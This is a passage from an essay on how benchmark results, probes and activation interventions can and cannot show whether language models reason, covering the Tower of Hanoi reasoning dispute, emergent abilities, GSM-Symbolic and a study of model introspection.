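Even a trial like that would show only whether the module helps. Saying that the team's model "recalls" or "plans" is a claim about what happens inside the model, which neither benchmark scores nor accepted bug fixes measure.

People infer that a model can reason because it solves arithmetic problems, or that it cannot because it fails at a puzzle. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they say on a given occasion. The distinction also helps in interpreting benchmark scores. Someone who knows how to multiply can still get a twelve-digit product wrong in their head, and a pupil who copied the right answer may not know how to multiply. To draw conclusions about competence from a score, researchers have to show that the test conditions neither hid the ability nor allowed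 the model to succeed without it.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move.

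The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles but almost no large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cited the result as further evidence that such models cannot reliably reason beyond their training distribution.

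Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the experiment's design. Six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. Lawsen also argued that the long lists of moves ran into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the 12-disk solution (40,950 tokens) fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but the 13-disk one (81,910) does not. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a statistical test.

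Output limits cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest Hanoi puzzles and the unsolvable crossings. They replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes around move 40, and that most models failed to take three pairs across the river, which needs only 11 moves. They also rejected the program test, because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data and a model could write one from memory.

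Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. It did far better on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, reliably taking 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where there are few ways to succeed. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

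The failure on the Tower of Hanoi survived the criticism, but it may not be a failure of reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a solution of *L* moves with probability

$$P = p^L$$

For a model that knows the procedure and gets 99% of its moves right, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
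| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The drop in accuracy looks like a collapse, although the model does the same thing at every puzzle size. Asking for a few moves at a time would not prevent the drop, because every move still has to be right. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random mistakes by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, and the model's accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. But a model without randomness can make the same mistake every time.

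An abrupt drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the process. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops, often of more than 50%. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if a model was genuinely reasoning and collapse suddenly if it was matching patterns. But they also give the formula above and note that it produces a sharp collapse, so their test could classify a careful but fallible reasoner as a pattern matcher.

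A constant error rate per move does not fit all the results either. At a constant rate, a model that typically makes its first mistake around move 40 would finish the 31-move, five-disk puzzle only about 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzles grew. The experiments do show that these models, most of them from 2025, could not dependably write out certain long or tightly constrained solutions without tools. They do not show whether the models knew the procedure, and Lawsen's programs do not show whether the models could have worked it out themselves.

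### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The same formula was central to an older dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On many graphs, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing as models grew, then rose sharply. Readers could easily take this rise as evidence that something new had appeared inside the larger models.

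In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule could produce the jump. Models may get steadily better at single steps as they grow, while the benchmark gives credit only when every step is right. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) sums up the argument by saying that if a score behaves like *x* to the power *n*, a few widely spaced points on its curve look like a leap.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 10 | All 10 right | All 30 right |
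|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% | 21.5% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% | 74.0% |

On the 30-step task, the first three models look equally poor and the last one seems to improve suddenly. With credit for each correct step, the same models improve steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many reported jumps became smooth curves when they changed the metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that they also produced artificial "emergence" in image models.

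Smooth metrics can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options, each equally likely to be correct. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 otherwise, which averages ¾ × 2 = 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, half as much, although both models ignore the question.

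That paper also found jumps that a continuous metric did not remove. Some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a threshold. The 2025 survey likewise lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, whose curves remain discontinuous. So the choice of metric explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. A smooth curve does not rule out a new process either, since the process could take over gradually.

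Leading models now routinely handle the disputed kinds of task, such as multi-step reasoning and coding, and the dispute is largely over, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these gains as contested. The way errors compound matters more than ever for agents, which may take a hundred steps on a task graded pass or fail. If an agent's reliability per step rises from 98% to 99%, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 13% to 37%. The pass rate is the right measure for a buyer who needs finished work, but its near-tripling is not evidence of a new ability.

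### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the new versions. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five from the total. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

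Each original score, however, comes from only 100 questions. For a model that gets 85% right, the standard error is up to 3.6 points. All the models answered the same 100 questions, so a slightly easy set would have raised every model's score. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and accounted for the shared difficulty of different versions of the same question. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which the design was meant to avoid, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

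A change that is not statistically significant may still be real, and 100 templates are too few to detect a small one. But difficulty with larger numbers is different from an inability to reason. In five of the eight models, the drop was also no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a Python program to do the arithmetic.

Random versions of a problem can also overstate a model's robustness. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the versions hardest for a model. They swapped names and numbers one at a time and kept the swaps that moved the model's internal states furthest from its states on versions it had solved. Scores fell by up to five times as much as on random versions. This is evidence about the worst case rather than the average, and the models all date from 2024.

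Newer models seem to have no trouble with added remarks that really are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on LessWrong, reports March 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. Apple had not released its questions with added remarks, so a model wrote 945 new ones for the tests, and these lowered scores about as much as Apple's had. Another model, GPT-5.5, then filtered out remarks that a sensible reader might use, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. It kept remarks such as one about days off in a month that the question did not ask about. On the 117 questions that remained, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no change.

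GPT-4o is the most informative case because Apple had also tested it and found that its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. It lost almost nothing on the filtered questions, so progress since 2024 cannot explain the difference. With only 117 questions, though, the test could miss a drop of about four points. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the remarks and a second model kept 36%. The two often disagreed, but the result was the same with either selection. The selection may also be circular, because a model asked to pick out ambiguous remarks may pick the ones that confuse models, so human reviewers would be a better check.

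### What behaviour can settle

Some philosophers would say that none of these experiments could have worked, because any finite set of answers is compatible with many inner processes. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Both Apple papers refer to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The objection is sound for claims about mechanism. If "the model plans" means that it represents a later step before it writes an earlier one, no list of its answers contains that representation.

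Researchers usually need to exclude only the plausible processes, and a well-chosen contrast can do that. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, more than any model could store, so a model that multiplies random pairs correctly without tools is not looking up the products. Similarly, a model that solves new versions of a GSM8K question is not reciting the original answer, though it may have memorised the template. Researchers could test whether the model uses every number in the question by adding a remark that changes the answer to some versions and an irrelevant remark to others. As in Luo and colleagues' logic problems, the contrast works only if the rival explanations predict different answers.

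Two researchers could accept every result above and still disagree about whether the models reason, because they define reasoning differently. Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence of valid steps from the start to the goal, which a simulator can check directly. Mirzadeh and colleagues define it as using logical steps to reach a *novel* goal, so their claim also depends on what was in the training data. I think behaviour can refute a specific account of the process, sometimes decisively, but establishing one usually takes evidence from inside the model.

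### Reading internal states

Researchers usually test claims about processes inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing that text. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, that does not by itself show that the model represents parts of speech, because the probe may have learned the distinction during its own training.

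Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

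A flexible probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels would have a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of only four points, so its high accuracy would reveal little about the model. A simpler probe that scored 97% and 71% would be much better evidence, but it would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

An untrained network is another useful control. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. When they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, some popular methods still highlighted much the same parts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations down into many simpler features. Automatic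 ratings of the features' interpretability were about the same for trained models and random ones. A random network can have features that are easy to describe, such as one that responds to a single word, because the words are in its input. If a method finds equally convincing features in an untrained network, it has not yet provided evidence of learned computation.

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares interpretability methods on common tasks. One part scores how well a method finds the connections in a network that produce a given behaviour. In the other, a method identifies where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in a sum, and the benchmark tests the result by altering the model's state at that place. On this part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's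 ordinary neurons. A good MIB score is a reason to trust a method on similar tasks, but a claim about a different process in another model still needs its own controls.

### Changing an internal state

Altering a model's internal state gives stronger evidence that the model uses that state than reading it does, just as an experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. Suppose a probe identifies Italy from a model's activations while the model answers a question about Italy's capital. The probe may be detecting information that nothing later in the network uses. But if researchers replace those activations with the ones from the same question about France, and the model then answers "Paris", the activations evidently affect the answer.

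The memory team can do something similar without access to the model's internals, because its agent's notes are plain text. It could replace a file name in a note with the name of another real file and see which file the agent opens. If the agent follows the altered note, the content of the notes guides its actions, at least when a note names the wrong file.

The results of interventions can be hard to interpret. An intervention may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, so the result may be weak evidence of how the model normally operates. If removing a component has no effect, another part of the network may have compensated for it, which researchers have observed and call the Hydra effect. If an intervention does have an effect, it may have damaged the model generally rather than changed only what the researchers intended.

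*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) controls for several of these problems in testing whether language models can tell when someone has changed their internal computation. The question matters because some methods of overseeing AI rely on models' reports about themselves. Ferrara gave eight open models ordinary benchmark questions, altered their activations at one layer, and asked them whether anything had changed. Each of the study's comparisons addresses a different rival explanation or possible fault.

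| Comparison | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Sham run, with nothing altered | A model that reports a change every time |
| Random alteration with an equal effect on the model's output | A model that notices disruption in general |
| Unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text | A model that infers the change from its own writing |
| Probe on the same activations | An alteration that leaves nothing to detect |
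| Model trained to report such alterations | A test too insensitive to find a real ability |

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model's response points more strongly to a change in an altered run than in a sham run, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, as does always answering yes. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from the two models that Ferrara tested most thoroughly, the AUROC was 0.5007. The other six models, tested on far fewer runs, also showed no reliable ability to detect the changes.

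The last two comparisons make it less likely that this null result came from a bad test. The trained model reported all 100 new examples of the type of alteration it had learned to report, and raised no false alarms in 100 sham runs. Probes distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other (46 and 36 of 48 cases). Ferrara also retrained each probe 200 times on shuffled labels, and no retrained probe was as accurate as the original. The alteration had therefore left a clear trace that the models' answers did not reflect.

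Ferrara puts any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points, but that figure accounts only for sampling error. The main analysis excluded runs with unreadable answers. Counting those answers as "no change" shifted a related measure of discrimination by 32 times its original size and reversed its sign. The control for general disruption was also incomplete. The random alteration had nearly the same effect on the output as the real one in only one of the eight models. In another it was about 40% more disruptive, and in the other six Ferrara matched the two alterations only in size. This weakness would matter a great deal if a model had passed, but it matters little for a null result because there is no success that general disruption could explain.

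Despite the null result, the alteration did affect Qwen2.5-7B's output. The model answered the yes-or-no question with "no change" almost every time, but it stated lower confidence when its activations had been altered, and this confidence distinguished altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The alteration may have lowered confidence simply by disrupting the model, so the drop isn't evidence that the model was observing itself. Larger models may also behave differently. In an earlier experiment by Lindsey, on which Ferrara's design builds, a large model sometimes detected that researchers had planted a concept in its activations, and production models gave no false positives in 100 sham trials.

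A correct report would still have two possible explanations. The model might have detected the change and described it, or the change might have directly pushed it towards words like "something is different". Ferrara calls the second case leakage and proposes to test for it by gradually weakening the change. If a model could still report changes too faint to affect the rest of its output, leakage would be much less likely.
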